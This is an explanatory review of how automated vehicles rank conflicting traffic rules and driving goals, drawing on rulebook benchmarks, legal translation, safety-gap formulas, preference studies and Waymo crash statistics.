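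Within a class, losses can offset each other as they do in a weighted sum. If clearance and delay shared a class, the AV could pass with one centimetre too little clearance rather than follow for 600 m, but a long enough delay would also justify a dangerously close pass. A designer could limit the trade by putting any pass under 1 m in a higher class. Grouping therefore lets the designer decide which trades the car may never make, though trades within a class still need weights.

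### ScenicRules

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, built a benchmark that scores planners against a rulebook. (This Chang is not the philosopher of parity.) They took 19 rules from earlier research. Since 19 rules allow more than 10³⁵ priority orders, they sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups, from the top down:

- safety-critical rules, such as not hitting people or vehicles;
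- road compliance, such as staying on the correct side;
- safety-enhancing rules, such as keeping a distance from other road users;
- social interpretability, which makes the car's behaviour easier to predict;
- precautionary measures against risks that could develop later;
- progress and passenger comfort, which are separate groups at the bottom.

In the cyclist example, this order selects A, because following the cyclist only reduces progress. With a clearance threshold of 1.5 m, it also ranks the narrow pass above crossing into an empty oncoming lane, because staying on the correct side of the road belongs to a higher group than clearance. Many cyclists would rank those two options the other way around.

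Chang and colleagues call the order a baseline and expect users to change it with the context. An ambulance on a call may put progress above road compliance and drive against traffic. At a busy junction, where hesitation confuses people, predictability should rank higher. A car with weak brakes should give more priority to distance and precaution. The ambulance's change is easy to trigger because the crew knows when it is on a call, but somebody has to define "busy" before the software can change the order at a junction.

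The baseline agreed with people's majority preference in 80.9 per cent of comparisons between recorded paths, while the typical individual agreed with the majority about 84 per cent of the time. Choosing a separate order for each traffic scene raised the rulebook's agreement to about 86 per cent. That gain is weak evidence that context matters, because the search kept a change only if it raised agreement, so the figure could not have fallen. A more informative example is the case where pedestrians walked towards the car. The baseline favoured swerving to keep a distance, but most people wanted the car to hold its course.

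The benchmark has 227 scenarios, 200 of which cover ordinary traffic, half with two other vehicles and half with a pedestrian as well. The other 27 are near-accidents that the researchers reconstructed from California collision reports with help from a language model. In each scenario, details such as speed and braking force can vary within a range. A search program tried 30 combinations per scenario, using earlier results to look for failures.

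The researchers tested two planners, one that followed a given path using hand-written control rules and one that had learned to drive through reinforcement learning. The severity score below runs from 0, if the planner breaks no rules, to 1, if it breaks them all. Breaking a high-priority rule raises the score more than breaking a low-priority one.

| Scenarios | Hand-written: average severity | Hand-written: runs with a violation | Learned: average severity | Learned: runs with a violation |
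|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, vehicles only | 0.127 | 76.6% | 0.134 | 96.9% |
| Ordinary, with a pedestrian | 0.124 | 86.4% | 0.161 | 97.7% |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 0.470 | 99.3% | 0.252 | 96.5% |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.265 | 98.0% | 0.105 | 92.7% |

The learned planner did somewhat worse in ordinary traffic and much better in near-accidents. The violation rates are high because breaking any one rule counts and the search targeted situations likely to cause violations. They are a poor guide to how often either planner would break rules on a normal trip, and neither is a commercial system. The severity score also ignores how badly a planner breaks each rule, so a light touch and a full-speed crash add the same amount.

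The wording of the rules also affected the results. When Chang and colleagues checked only whether the centre of the car was on the correct side, rather than the whole car, the rulebook gave a different result in 69 comparisons.

### Translating the Highway Code and two Nevada laws

Traffic law rarely includes such precise measures. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, reviewed all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code and wrote 313 machine-readable ones. Their program takes as input what an AV has detected and what it plans to do, then returns a list of actions. Each action is labelled "must" if the law requires it or "should" if the code only advises it. Separate rules apply in emergencies.

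The program leaves some decisions to the AV and its developer. The code requires headlights when visibility is "seriously reduced", which it explains as generally being unable to see for more than 100 metres. The program applies this rule when the AV reports seriously reduced visibility, so the developer still has to decide how to measure it. The program also doesn't check for conflicts between rules. Collenette and colleagues expect a "must" to override a "should", but if two pieces of advice conflict, the AV chooses. They also noticed that the code ranks a police officer's directions above temporary signs, and temporary signs above permanent ones, but they did not build this ranking into the program.

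Translators can also disagree with one another. In an experiment published in 2022, Motional and Kontrol, a company that makes software for checking whether vehicles obey traffic law, separately translated two Nevada laws into formal rules. One law covers when drivers must yield at a junction and depends heavily on judgement. The other sets distances for using turn signals and looks much easier to translate. The teams agreed beforehand on a template for each rule, which included its purpose and legal source, when it applies, and a logical statement of what counts as a violation.

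Motional and Kontrol used similar mathematics for space and time but read the laws differently. Motional looked for the purpose of each law and wrote broader, stricter rules. Kontrol kept as close to the text as it could and assumed that other laws covered anything the text left out. For example, the signalling law sets a minimum distance but no maximum. Motional added a maximum from other sources, and Kontrol didn't.

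The law on yielding doesn't define the term, and it is unclear who must give way when two cars approach at very different speeds. A strict translation could require the yielding car to wait until the other has left the junction, while a lenient one could apply only to the area where their paths cross. The lenient version also requires predicting where both cars will go, which developers do in different ways.

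Even Nevada's signalling law was hard to translate. It requires a signal for at least the last 100 feet before a turn in a business or residential district and 300 feet elsewhere. A car that has just joined a road 80 feet before its next turn cannot comply. Another Nevada law forbids driving more than 200 feet in a centre turn lane before turning left, so outside those districts a driver cannot signal for 300 feet within the lane. One solution is to count signalling from before the car enters the lane, but the law doesn't specify whether entering the lane is a separate manoeuvre. Read literally, the signalling law might also require a signal on a bend, because it covers any turn "from a direct course".

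This is good evidence that competent engineers can read one law in two ways, but two laws and two teams are too few to show how often that happens. The teams might have agreed more if they had been building the same product. Motional needed rules for driving, while Kontrol mainly wanted to check a car's behaviour in real time, when software may have data from only a short stretch of the trip. The published comparison concentrates on phrases that could lead to different readings instead of setting the two translations side by side. It also includes no court ruling on which reading was correct, and no test drives under each version to see whether the difference mattered.

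### From "reasonable and prudent" to metres

The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for traffic law in American states, forbids following another vehicle more closely than is "reasonable and prudent", given the speed, the traffic and the road. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that an AV needs an actual distance to apply this rule.

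Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, supplies one. It is a set of rules meant to prevent all collisions if everyone follows them. The minimum gap to the car in front is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the follower's speed, u is the front car's speed, and ρ is the follower's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the follower accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes as hard as B.

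Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the follower might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time. As in the earlier braking example, the follower brakes at 6 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². The minimum gap is then 15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 56.25, or about 39 m, which takes 1.3 seconds to cover. If the follower can count on braking at only 4 m/s², the gap grows to about 79 m, or 2.6 seconds. The earlier lane formula gives about 2,450 cars an hour for the first gap and about 1,280 for the second.

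The formula makes every assumption explicit, which is an improvement on "prudent". But the law doesn't specify the response and braking values, and changing one of them doubled the gap. Whoever sets these values is deciding how much road capacity to give up for safety. D'Amato and colleagues also note that the RSS distance is considerably longer than the law requires, because it is meant to guarantee that no collision occurs.

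Regulators can instead set a standard by describing a competent and careful human driver. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, uses models of such a driver to judge which collisions an AV should be able to avoid, for example when another car cuts in. In one model, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and a further 0.75 seconds to start braking, by which time a car at 60 km/h has travelled about 19 m. In a second model, the driver continuously grades the danger and can brake gently before the situation becomes critical.

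Olleja and colleagues compared the two models with real drivers and found that one reacts later than the drivers and the other earlier. The models therefore set different standards for the "competent and careful" driving required of an AV. An AV tested against the slower model can pass despite a crash that an ordinary driver would have avoided, while one tested against the quicker model can fail for a crash that most drivers would also have had.

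### When an automated vehicle may break a rule

Chang and colleagues describe two real cases in which an AV left its normal path. In Austin, a scooter rider fell in front of a Waymo, which swerved into the next lane and almost into oncoming traffic. In the other case, a Tesla made the ride more comfortable by entering the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Most people would excuse the first manoeuvre more readily than the second, and a theory of justified rule-breaking should explain why.

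Henry Prakken, who studies artificial intelligence and law, argued in 2017 that an AV's behaviour should be rule-guided rather than rule-governed. A rule-governed car does whatever the rules require, while a rule-guided car weighs traffic law alongside social conventions, people's goals and common sense, which sometimes override it. The rule-guided car's software still has to represent what the law requires, or it couldn't detect when it was making an exception.

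D'Amato and colleagues, who include the Stanford engineer J. Christian Gerdes, think the law already contains the exceptions an AV needs. They rank the duty to take due care towards every road user first, avoiding harm second and obeying the traffic code third. The AV may break the code only to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, and only if no lawful manoeuvre would do and breaking the code would cause less harm and put nobody else at risk.

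The argument rests on the defence of necessity, under which a court can excuse someone who broke the law to prevent a greater harm. Florida's jury instructions require, among other things, that the danger was real and imminent and that the defendant had no reasonable alternative. A Texas court has said that leaving a lane can be lawful if a driver prudently avoids a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed. The Waymo's swerve fits this reasoning well, but the Tesla's does only if the puddle was itself dangerous.

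The AV has to follow the cyclist for the whole 600 m, even with an empty lane beside it, because delay is not an imminent collision. The answer could change if the law were less explicit. Where a law allows drivers to cross the line to get around an "obstruction", D'Amato and colleagues would let an AV treat a double-parked car as one and pass it when reasonably safe. It is harder to call a cyclist moving at 15 km/h an obstruction, and many cyclists would object to the term.

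D'Amato and colleagues admit that strict compliance may make AVs slower than human drivers. They want developers who think a law is pointless to raise it with regulators, because the public has no say when companies choose which laws their cars obey. Strict compliance also means that a whole fleet follows a change in the law, which human drivers rarely do. This is a strong argument against leaving the exceptions to developers, but it is less persuasive to the people stuck behind the cyclist, because they may wait years for a legislature to act. Prakken's view would let the AV consider what drivers normally do there, but it leaves open who decides when custom outweighs the law.

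The cases that D'Amato and colleagues cite for the necessity argument concern human drivers, whom a court judges after a single emergency. A court might judge a developer differently, because the developer writes the exception in advance for thousands of cars.

The ranking has harsh consequences when every option is bad. Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the AV can't stop in time. If the oncoming lane is empty, the AV should cross a double yellow line to avoid the collision. If swerving would bring it too close to an oncoming car, the AV should stay in its lane, brake as hard as it can and hit the pedestrian. The rule protects the people in the oncoming car, who did nothing to create the danger, and it means the software doesn't have to compare lives.

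But "too close" includes passes that would not end in a crash. The AV must stay outside a margin around each road user, and the wider the designer makes that margin, the more often the AV has to rule out a swerve that would have hurt nobody. D'Amato and colleagues warn against excessive margins for this reason. A developer who widened the margin to protect oncoming drivers would make the car more likely to hit a pedestrian.

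## Surveys, interviews and driving studies of what people prefer

A developer could base safety margins and rule priorities on what people want. Researchers have studied these preferences by asking people to choose victims in imaginary crashes, judge ordinary manoeuvres, and ride in simulated cars. Developers also train software directly on recorded driving and on people's ratings of it.

### Choosing who dies

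Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), with 1,928 participants in the United States. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 people said it would be more moral for an AV to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In a later survey, participants imagined riding with a relative and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of AV. The typical rating was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. In the last survey, the typical willingness to buy an AV was 59 without a law requiring AVs to make that sacrifice and 21 with one.

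These answers are consistent, just as someone can support a tax and still prefer not to pay it. But they leave a developer unsure which preference to follow. The buying question also made self-protection especially attractive by putting the relative inside the car rather than on the crossing. The result matters less for robotaxis, whose riders don't buy the vehicle. Not all surveys find the same approval of sacrifice. Suryana and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Liu and Liu in which participants favoured AVs that protect their occupants whatever the consequences.

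The Moral Machine, a website that Awad and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2018, collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Each visitor answered thirteen dilemmas with two options each, such as saving the passengers or the pedestrians. According to *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, the designers varied the victims' age, fitness and social status, among other things. The strongest preferences overall were for saving humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

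Awad and colleagues grouped countries by their answers into three broad clusters. A Western cluster covered North America and much of Europe. An Eastern cluster, which included Japan, Taiwan and several mainly Muslim countries, had a weaker preference for saving the young. A Southern cluster, largely Latin American, had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets and a stronger one for saving women and fit people. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

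The sample isn't representative, despite the large number of answers. Visitors chose to take part and needed internet access, and those who gave personal details were mostly young, male and college-educated. There were few older people, who have the most to lose from a preference for the young.

Noothigattu and colleagues turned the answers into a decision procedure in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018). They used about 18 million choices by 1.3 million people to estimate how much weight each person gave to more than 20 features, such as the number of children or whether a pedestrian was crossing legally. They then averaged these weights into one model, which could rank the options in a dilemma that nobody had voted on. The method avoids voting cycles by assuming that all preferences have a particular mathematical form, but Arrow's theorem still applies to preferences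 that don't.

The averaged model nearly always picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models. But this only compares models with each other, and each individual model was estimated from about 14 choices, fewer than the number of weights. Averaging can also erase firm opinions. Suppose one voter gives passengers a weight of 3 and pedestrians 1, and another does the reverse. The average is 2 for each, so the system would be indifferent between a passenger and a pedestrian even though both voters have a clear preference.

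### Are crash dilemmas any use?

*Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* argues that these cases are too contrived to be useful in practice and should not inform engineering or policy. One reason for doubt is that the cases assume certainty. The Moral Machine's creators acknowledged, as *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* notes, that participants knew exactly who was in the road and who would die. An AV can only estimate both, and it can usually brake.

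Some people who run dilemma experiments agree with part of this criticism. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* says that these dilemmas largely exaggerate the moral decisions AVs will face day to day. It suggests studying how assertively an AV should drive in heavy traffic, when it should overtake a slow vehicle, and whether it should speed for a passenger who is seriously ill or has a connection to catch.

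In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) defends the dilemmas against four arguments, including that the crashes won't happen and that they differ morally from real ones. A thought experiment, like a laboratory experiment, can isolate one consideration even if the situation never occurs. For instance, if people would save five pedestrians over one passenger, but not one pedestrian over one passenger, their choices show that the number of lives matters to them.

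This is a good defence of using dilemmas to find out which considerations matter, but a weaker one of using the answers to program a car, because the answers don't show how many seconds of delay are worth ten centimetres of clearance. Suryana and colleagues read too much into the Moral Machine when they cite it as evidence of broad consensus that minimising risk should guide AVs. Its participants chose between certain deaths and had no option that merely lowered a risk.

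De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021), in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, propose testing AVs on common sense as part of a test of the rules of the road. They list six qualities to check:

- safe: the AV does not harm others or expose them to unreasonable risk;
- predictable: people can anticipate its manoeuvres from its past behaviour;
- reasonable: it does not offend people's sense of logic or justice;
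- uniform: it treats situations alike if they seem alike;
- comfortable: the ride is smooth, both physically and psychologically;
- explainable: people can follow a story of cause and effect behind what it did.

Censi and Frazzoli, who co-wrote the paper and had also worked on rulebooks, suggest with their colleagues thinking of a hierarchy of preferences instead of a single right answer. It might put safety first, the rules of the road second and traffic flow third. In the cyclist example, this order would keep the AV behind the cyclist for 600 m, which several people might call unreasonable. The test therefore needs somebody to judge what is reasonable, and the judges may disagree as everyone else does. It still has an advantage over the dilemmas, because the judges would be considering everyday driving.

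### Asking experts about ordinary driving

Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 AV experts about ordinary driving and about overtaking a cyclist. They approached 35 people, first through their own professional networks and then through referrals. The paper says the participants came from seven countries, but its list shows only four, with seven people working in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and one in Israel. Nobody took part as a regulator, a resident or an ordinary cyclist. The researchers suggest including regulators, insurers and urban planners in later work.

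Before showing the cyclist video, the interviewers asked what an AV should consider when planning a manoeuvre, which moral aspects mattered and how those would affect the plan. The researchers then divided the answers into statements and noted for each what the AV should do, why, and whose reason it was. For example, if an expert said that an AV should slow down near pedestrians to keep them safe, slowing down was the behaviour and the pedestrians' safety was the reason. When an expert gave no explicit reason, the researchers sometimes inferred one from the context.

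They ended up with 13 categories of reasons. Five match the criteria of safety, lawfulness, efficiency, comfort and fairness. Another five concern the AV's relations with society:

- social legitimacy, meaning that other people see the driving as fair and courteous;
- adaptation to local culture and norms;
- managing interactions with other people on the road;
- acceptance by users and the public;
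- responsibility for the environment.

The last three are about the system itself: monitoring the road continuously, giving proper warning before a human has to take over, and not relying on that human to stay alert.

Some categories had much more support than others. Five of them (public acceptance, the environment and the three about the system) each came from a single expert, and three experts between them supplied all five. Designers can use the list to check whether they have forgotten something, but its length is weak evidence of what experts as a group consider important.

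Some experts also answered differently when they considered a specific case. In response to general questions, four called obeying traffic law a social duty or moral baseline, but after watching the video, two of the four gave reasons why the AV should cross the double yellow line. Another expert thought AVs should obey the law at roundabouts even where local drivers ignore it, but should match the speed of surrounding traffic when keeping to the limit would be more dangerous. These positions are compatible if safety comes first, but a developer who had heard only the general answers would have programmed the car to drive in ways some of these experts did not want.

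Nearly everyone put safety first, but that didn't determine which manoeuvre they preferred. One expert expected the AV to stay behind the cyclist because passing was risky, while another wanted it to pass because holding up traffic was risky.

Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from the answers. AVs must always prioritise safety. They should favour practical solutions if strict legality conflicts with comfort, efficiency or the environment, "provided that safety is fully maintained". And they should obey the law by default, with carefully limited exceptions. The safety condition in the second guideline is hard to apply. Taken literally, it would forbid the overtaking that several of the experts recommended, because crossing into the oncoming lane always adds some risk. A looser reading needs a limit on acceptable risk, which the interviews didn't provide.

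### Choosing between two drives

Comparing pairs of manoeuvres can give more precise answers. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) used 92 traffic scenarios, with several ways of driving through each one. Annotators saw two drives at a time and chose the better one. The researchers scored how badly each drive violated each of 14 rules, and used the scores to predict the annotators' choices. They compared a rulebook that experts had written independently of the data with statistical models trained on the choices.

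An invented example shows how such a model can extract priorities from choices. Suppose annotators compare following the cyclist with crossing the solid line while the other lane is empty. When crossing saves 20 seconds, 20 per cent of them prefer it, and when it saves 80 seconds, 50 per cent do. A common model, logistic regression, gives the share that prefers crossing as

1 / (1 + e^(L − w × t))

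where t is the number of seconds saved, w is the weight of a second and L is the weight of crossing the line. The two results give a w of about 0.023 and an L of about 1.85, so crossing the line is as bad as losing 80 seconds. For the 101 seconds in the original example, the model predicts that 62 per cent would prefer to cross.

The 62 per cent figure could mean that every annotator finds the choice close and would pick crossing about six times out of ten, or that 62 per cent are firmly in favour and 38 per cent are firmly against. Researchers would need repeated answers from the same people to distinguish these cases. Only in the second would the AV be overriding a settled minority.

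Helou and colleagues found that the 14 rules were enough to predict the choices accurately. The handwritten rulebook did somewhat worse than the best trained models, but people could read it and see why it ranked one drive above another. The choices also suggested possible improvements, including new rules. This is a sensible way to use a crowd, because surprising results lead the experts to re-examine a rule but don't automatically overrule them.

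However, the annotators had nothing at stake, since they weren't late for work and no car was passing close to them. If most of them drive and few cycle, their choices will reflect a driver's view of what a cyclist should put up with. A developer could check for this by fitting the model separately to people who cycle every day and people who never do. If the cyclists gave the line a weight of 40 seconds and the non-cyclists 120, no single figure would represent both groups.

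### Riding in the car

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?*, Basu and colleagues (2017) recorded 15 people driving in a simulator and later had them ride in a simulated AV. The AV drove in several styles, including an aggressive one, a defensive one and the participant's own, and participants weren't told which was which. They tended to prefer a style significantly more defensive than their own. They also tended to prefer whichever style they believed was theirs, although they actually drove more aggressively than that. Their preferences varied with the traffic situation.

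With 15 participants, the study can't show how common the pattern is, and riders in a simulator know they can't get hurt. But it casts doubt on personalising an AV by recording and copying its owner's driving, because the car would then be too aggressive for many owners.

Basu and colleagues asked only riders. The long following distance a rider prefers may delay the drivers behind, and the gentle braking a rider likes may worry a pedestrian who can't tell whether the car will stop. One of Suryana and colleagues' experts noted that pedestrians read a car's slowing down as a sign that it will yield. A car might therefore need to slow earlier or more firmly to make this clear to pedestrians than it would for the rider's comfort.

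To compare these points of view directly, people in different positions would need to judge the same manoeuvre. In the questionnaire from the 2025 expert interviews, the experts imagined themselves in each position instead. The questionnaire shows an AV partly using the opposite lane to overtake a cyclist, and divides the manoeuvre into seven moments. The experts scored from 0 to 100 how far the AV considered their intentions at each moment, first as its passenger, then as the cyclist and finally as the policymaker who had the line between the lanes painted.

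Scoring each moment separately is a good idea, because a pass can suit the cyclist until the car pulls back in too early. But the same experts imagined all three roles, and imagining a bicycle ride isn't the same as riding with a car alongside. The questionnaire also describes this overtaking as ignoring the passenger's wish to arrive on time, apparently because text was copied by mistake from the option of staying behind. This could have lowered the passenger's scores. Suryana and colleagues leave the analysis of these answers to later work.

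### How demonstrations and ratings train a driving model

Current driving models learn mostly from demonstrations, which are recordings of people driving. Developers can then use ratings to correct what the model has learned. Poutine, a model that Rowe and colleagues presented in 2025, uses both:

1. The model sees camera images from recorded drives and learns to predict the path the human driver took. The recordings cover 83 hours of ordinary driving and 11 hours of unusual situations.
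2. Human raters score alternative paths through particular traffic scenes from 0 to 10. Poutine's developers used fewer than 500 of these scenes, which came from Waymo.
3. The model proposes several paths for each scene. A path close to one that the raters scored highly earns a high reward, and a path far from every rated one earns less.
4. The training program adjusts the model so that it produces the better-rewarded paths more often, then repeats the process.

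Poutine, a driving model, won a 2025 Waymo competition with an average score of 7.99 out of 10. Its first training step teaches it what drivers do (an empirical expectation), and the ratings add some information about what raters think a driver ought to do. That information comes from fewer than 500 scenes, which is a small basis. A rater who dislikes hesitation will make the model drive a little more boldly in scenes like the rated ones, and there is no separate score for people outside the car.

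Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers an objective function from demonstrations. It looks for a reward under which the recorded drivers did at least as well as they could have by driving any other way. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, explains that infinitely many rewards pass this test, which is the method's basic problem. One of them gives zero points for everything, so all driving is equally good.

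A common solution is to assume that people choose better drives more often, but not always. In the standard version, the probability of a drive is proportional to e raised to its total reward, so a drive worth one more point is about 2.7 times as likely. The program then searches for the reward that makes the recorded drives most probable. If drivers keep giving cyclists 1.5 m of room even though they lose time, the program gives clearance a high weight relative to delay.

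### When the recordings come from different drivers

This approach usually assumes that all the recorded drivers want the same thing. Suppose half the drivers at a junction pull out immediately and safely clear it before a crossing car arrives, while the other half wait a safe eight seconds until that car has gone. A program that averaged their starting times would pull out after four seconds, which none of the drivers did, possibly into the crossing car's path.

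Koev tested what happens in practice with IQ-Learn, a method of inverse reinforcement learning. He first trained three artificial expert drivers. The egoistic one was designed to consider only its own trip, the altruistic one only its effect on other vehicles, and the prosocial one both equally. He then trained a new driver on equal amounts of driving from each. In the most realistic of his three test environments, a simulated four-way junction without signals, a trip ended when the car arrived, collided or reached the 20-second limit.

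| Driver | Collided (%) | Arrived (%) | Ran out of time (%) | Average speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic expert | 29 | 70 | 1 | 28 |
| Prosocial expert | 25 | 54 | 21 | 16 |
| Altruistic expert | 29 | 0 | 71 | 6 |
| Average of the three experts | 28 | 41 | 31 | 17 |
| Trained on the pool | 18 | 24 | 58 | 10 |
| Trained on the pool, egoistic target | 29 | 55 | 16 | 20 |
| Trained on the pool, prosocial target | 23 | 46 | 32 | 16 |
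| Trained on the pool, altruistic target | 11 | 1 | 88 | 4 |

The driver trained on the pool matched neither any of the three experts nor their average. It was slower and more hesitant, and it ran out of time almost twice as often as the experts did on average. Koev considers it closest to the prosocial expert, but it arrived less than half as often as that expert. In a simpler test on a grid of 49 squares, the pooled driver stopped before the junction and never crossed, even with no traffic. So training on a mix of drivers can produce driving more timid than their average, and a developer can't predict the result just by averaging the data.

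Koev's remedy is to let the designer choose a social target, and he defines it as an angle, α. The target score for each step of a drive is

cos α × (the car's own reward) + sin α × (its social impact)

At 0° only the car's own trip counts, at 90° only its effect on its neighbours counts, and at 45° both count equally. The training program still learns from all the recordings, but it also incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between the reward it has inferred and a scaled version of this target. The program is supposed to learn how to handle a car from the recordings and how to treat others from the target.

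The social impact is positive when the car slows down near the junction while others are approaching, and negative when it forces them to brake. With the weights in the thesis, a stopped car earns 0.2 points per nearby vehicle at each decision, once a second. A car that enters at full speed and makes another vehicle slow down by 4 m/s loses 0.8 points.

The two targets produced different drivers from the same pooled recordings. The egoistic driver reached its destination in 55 per cent of trips and the prosocial one in 46 per cent. Koev also reports that the prosocial learner collided less often than the prosocial expert, 23 per cent against 25. Results varied by about two percentage points between runs, so this difference is too small to be direct evidence, as Koev claims, that the learner had combined skills from the whole pool with one social style.

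The altruistic target exposes a flaw in the social term. A car that waits at the junction for ten seconds with three vehicles nearby earns 6 points, although Koev says that a car can't accumulate social reward passively. At 90° the car also isn't penalized for its own lack of progress, so the altruistic drivers hardly ever arrived. Knox and colleagues warned about this kind of loophole. Altruism is too favorable a label for the result, because a car that blocks its lane permanently doesn't help anybody behind it.

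The thesis also proposes checking a finished driver by calculating the angle from the rewards it earned. At the simulated junction, targets of 0°, 45° and 90° produced measured angles of 0°, 30° and 131°. An angle above 90° means the car scored positively for its effect on others but did badly on its own goals. An inspector who accepted Koev's definition of social impact could use this measurement to check whether a car matches its declared setting. That definition covers only vehicles, so a driver with a perfect prosocial score could still cut off a cyclist or a wheelchair user.

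All the drivers in these tests are artificial, and their collision rates are far too high for a real road. Real recordings aren't labelled for egoism or altruism, so a developer would need another way to check whether the target had worked. The table still shows a clear trade-off between riders and neighbours, since moving from the prosocial to the egoistic target gives riders nine more arrivals in every 100 trips and causes six more collisions. Koev calls the choice of the angle political, and points out that a delivery company in a hurry would have a financial reason to set it low.

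### Why a preference is not yet a justification

One person's preferences can conflict, so a developer who claims to follow people's preferences has already chosen which ones to follow. Bonnefon and colleagues' participants approved of one car but wanted to buy another. Basu and colleagues' riders disliked their own driving when they didn't recognise it. Two of the AV experts defended traffic law before recommending that an AV break it.

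Some preferences are also bad reasons for a policy. Moral Machine participants tended to save people of higher social status, such as executives, over homeless people. IATSS would forbid any such comparison, and a larger majority wouldn't make it fairer. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* uses the same data to argue that public attitudes should enter a deliberation that tests them against ethical principles and people's behaviour, and that some should be discarded. It also argues that public attitudes should carry more weight where reasonable people disagree than where there is an ethical consensus. *Goodness behind a wheel*, which studies moral judgements of realistic traffic simulations, describes a related "hybrid" approach that combines lay people's intuitions with expert judgement.

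*Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* summarises a different objection, from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, that trolley cases present the design of an AV as a purely moral problem and leave out the need for a political solution. The same is true of a rating or a recorded drive. If an AV passes a cyclist closely because 62 per cent of annotators preferred it, the cyclist can reasonably ask who those people were, whether they knew the risk, and why their convenience should count against someone else's safety. The developer can't answer these questions with the percentage alone, but could offer evidence that the pass is safe or point to a lawful decision in which cyclists had a say.

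## Records of deployed fleets: crashes, blocked streets and broken traffic rules

Evidence that a manoeuvre is safe has to come mostly from the road, because riders in a simulator can't get hurt and simulated traffic behaves as its designers expect. Most of this evidence is about Waymo, which publishes how many miles its driverless taxis cover.

### Crashes per mile

The most useful independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's driverless trips from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same urban areas and years. It covers about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and about 222 billion driven by people. For the kinds of crashes people usually report to the police, Smart Cities Dive gives rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo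 and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68 per cent lower.

The difference varied widely by city and type of crash, according to the preprint and IIHS's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

| Crashes compared | Waymo's rate relative to human drivers |
|---|---|
| All, Phoenix | 76% lower |
| All, Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| All, San Francisco | 35% lower |
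| All, Austin (small sample) | 4% higher |
| Crashes with an injury | 81% lower |
| Crashes involving a single vehicle | 85% lower |
| Running into the back of another vehicle | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 40% lower |

The raw crash reports for AVs and human drivers were not comparable. AV companies had to tell the federal government about almost any contact, and one report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers usually have to report only crashes that cause injury or more than about $1,000 in damage, and many don't report even those. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

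Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' accounts and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases. Of the 736 crashes from all companies, 159 met this standard. Waymo had 89 of these, including 64 without a human driver.

This method is subjective, but only a large error would erase the difference. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes in 50 million miles. The researchers counted 64, so they would have had to overlook about 139 reportable crashes, more than twice the number they counted, for Waymo's rate to match the human one. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because random variation would plausibly put the count between about 49 and 82.

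The comparison group is more open to doubt. The human figures cover whole urban areas, all hours and all types of vehicle, while Waymo served only parts of those areas. If its cars spent more time in dense districts, where crashes are more common, the comparison made Waymo look worse than it should have, which might partly explain the smaller difference in San Francisco. Avoiding the most difficult streets would bias the comparison in a service's favor.

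Teoh and colleagues also left out freeways, because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them in those years. The AV reports included no deaths, but the US has little more than one traffic death per 100 million miles driven, so 50 million miles were too few to expect even one.

Waymo's own headline figure is for rarer, more serious crashes. Hawkins, in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports the company's claim of 92 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and notes that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. By the autumn of 2026 Waymo was claiming 95 per cent fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The rise may mean very little, because a difference of one crash could produce it. If human drivers would have had 40 such crashes over the same distance, cutting the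 fleet's total from three to two would raise the reduction from 92.5 to 95 per cent.

### Incident counts without mileage

In the same federal reports, Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had 50 police-reportable crashes and Amazon's Zoox had 10. Neither company published the mileage needed to calculate its crash rate, so Zoox's low count doesn't show that it was safer than Cruise or Waymo. Zoox's rate would have been 0.5 crashes per million miles, well below Waymo's, if it had driven 20 million miles, but 5 per million, worse than the human average, if it had driven 2 million.

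Changes in reporting rules can also change the counts. In June 2025 the federal government stopped requiring reports of the most minor contacts, so raw totals would fall that year even if every car drove exactly as before.

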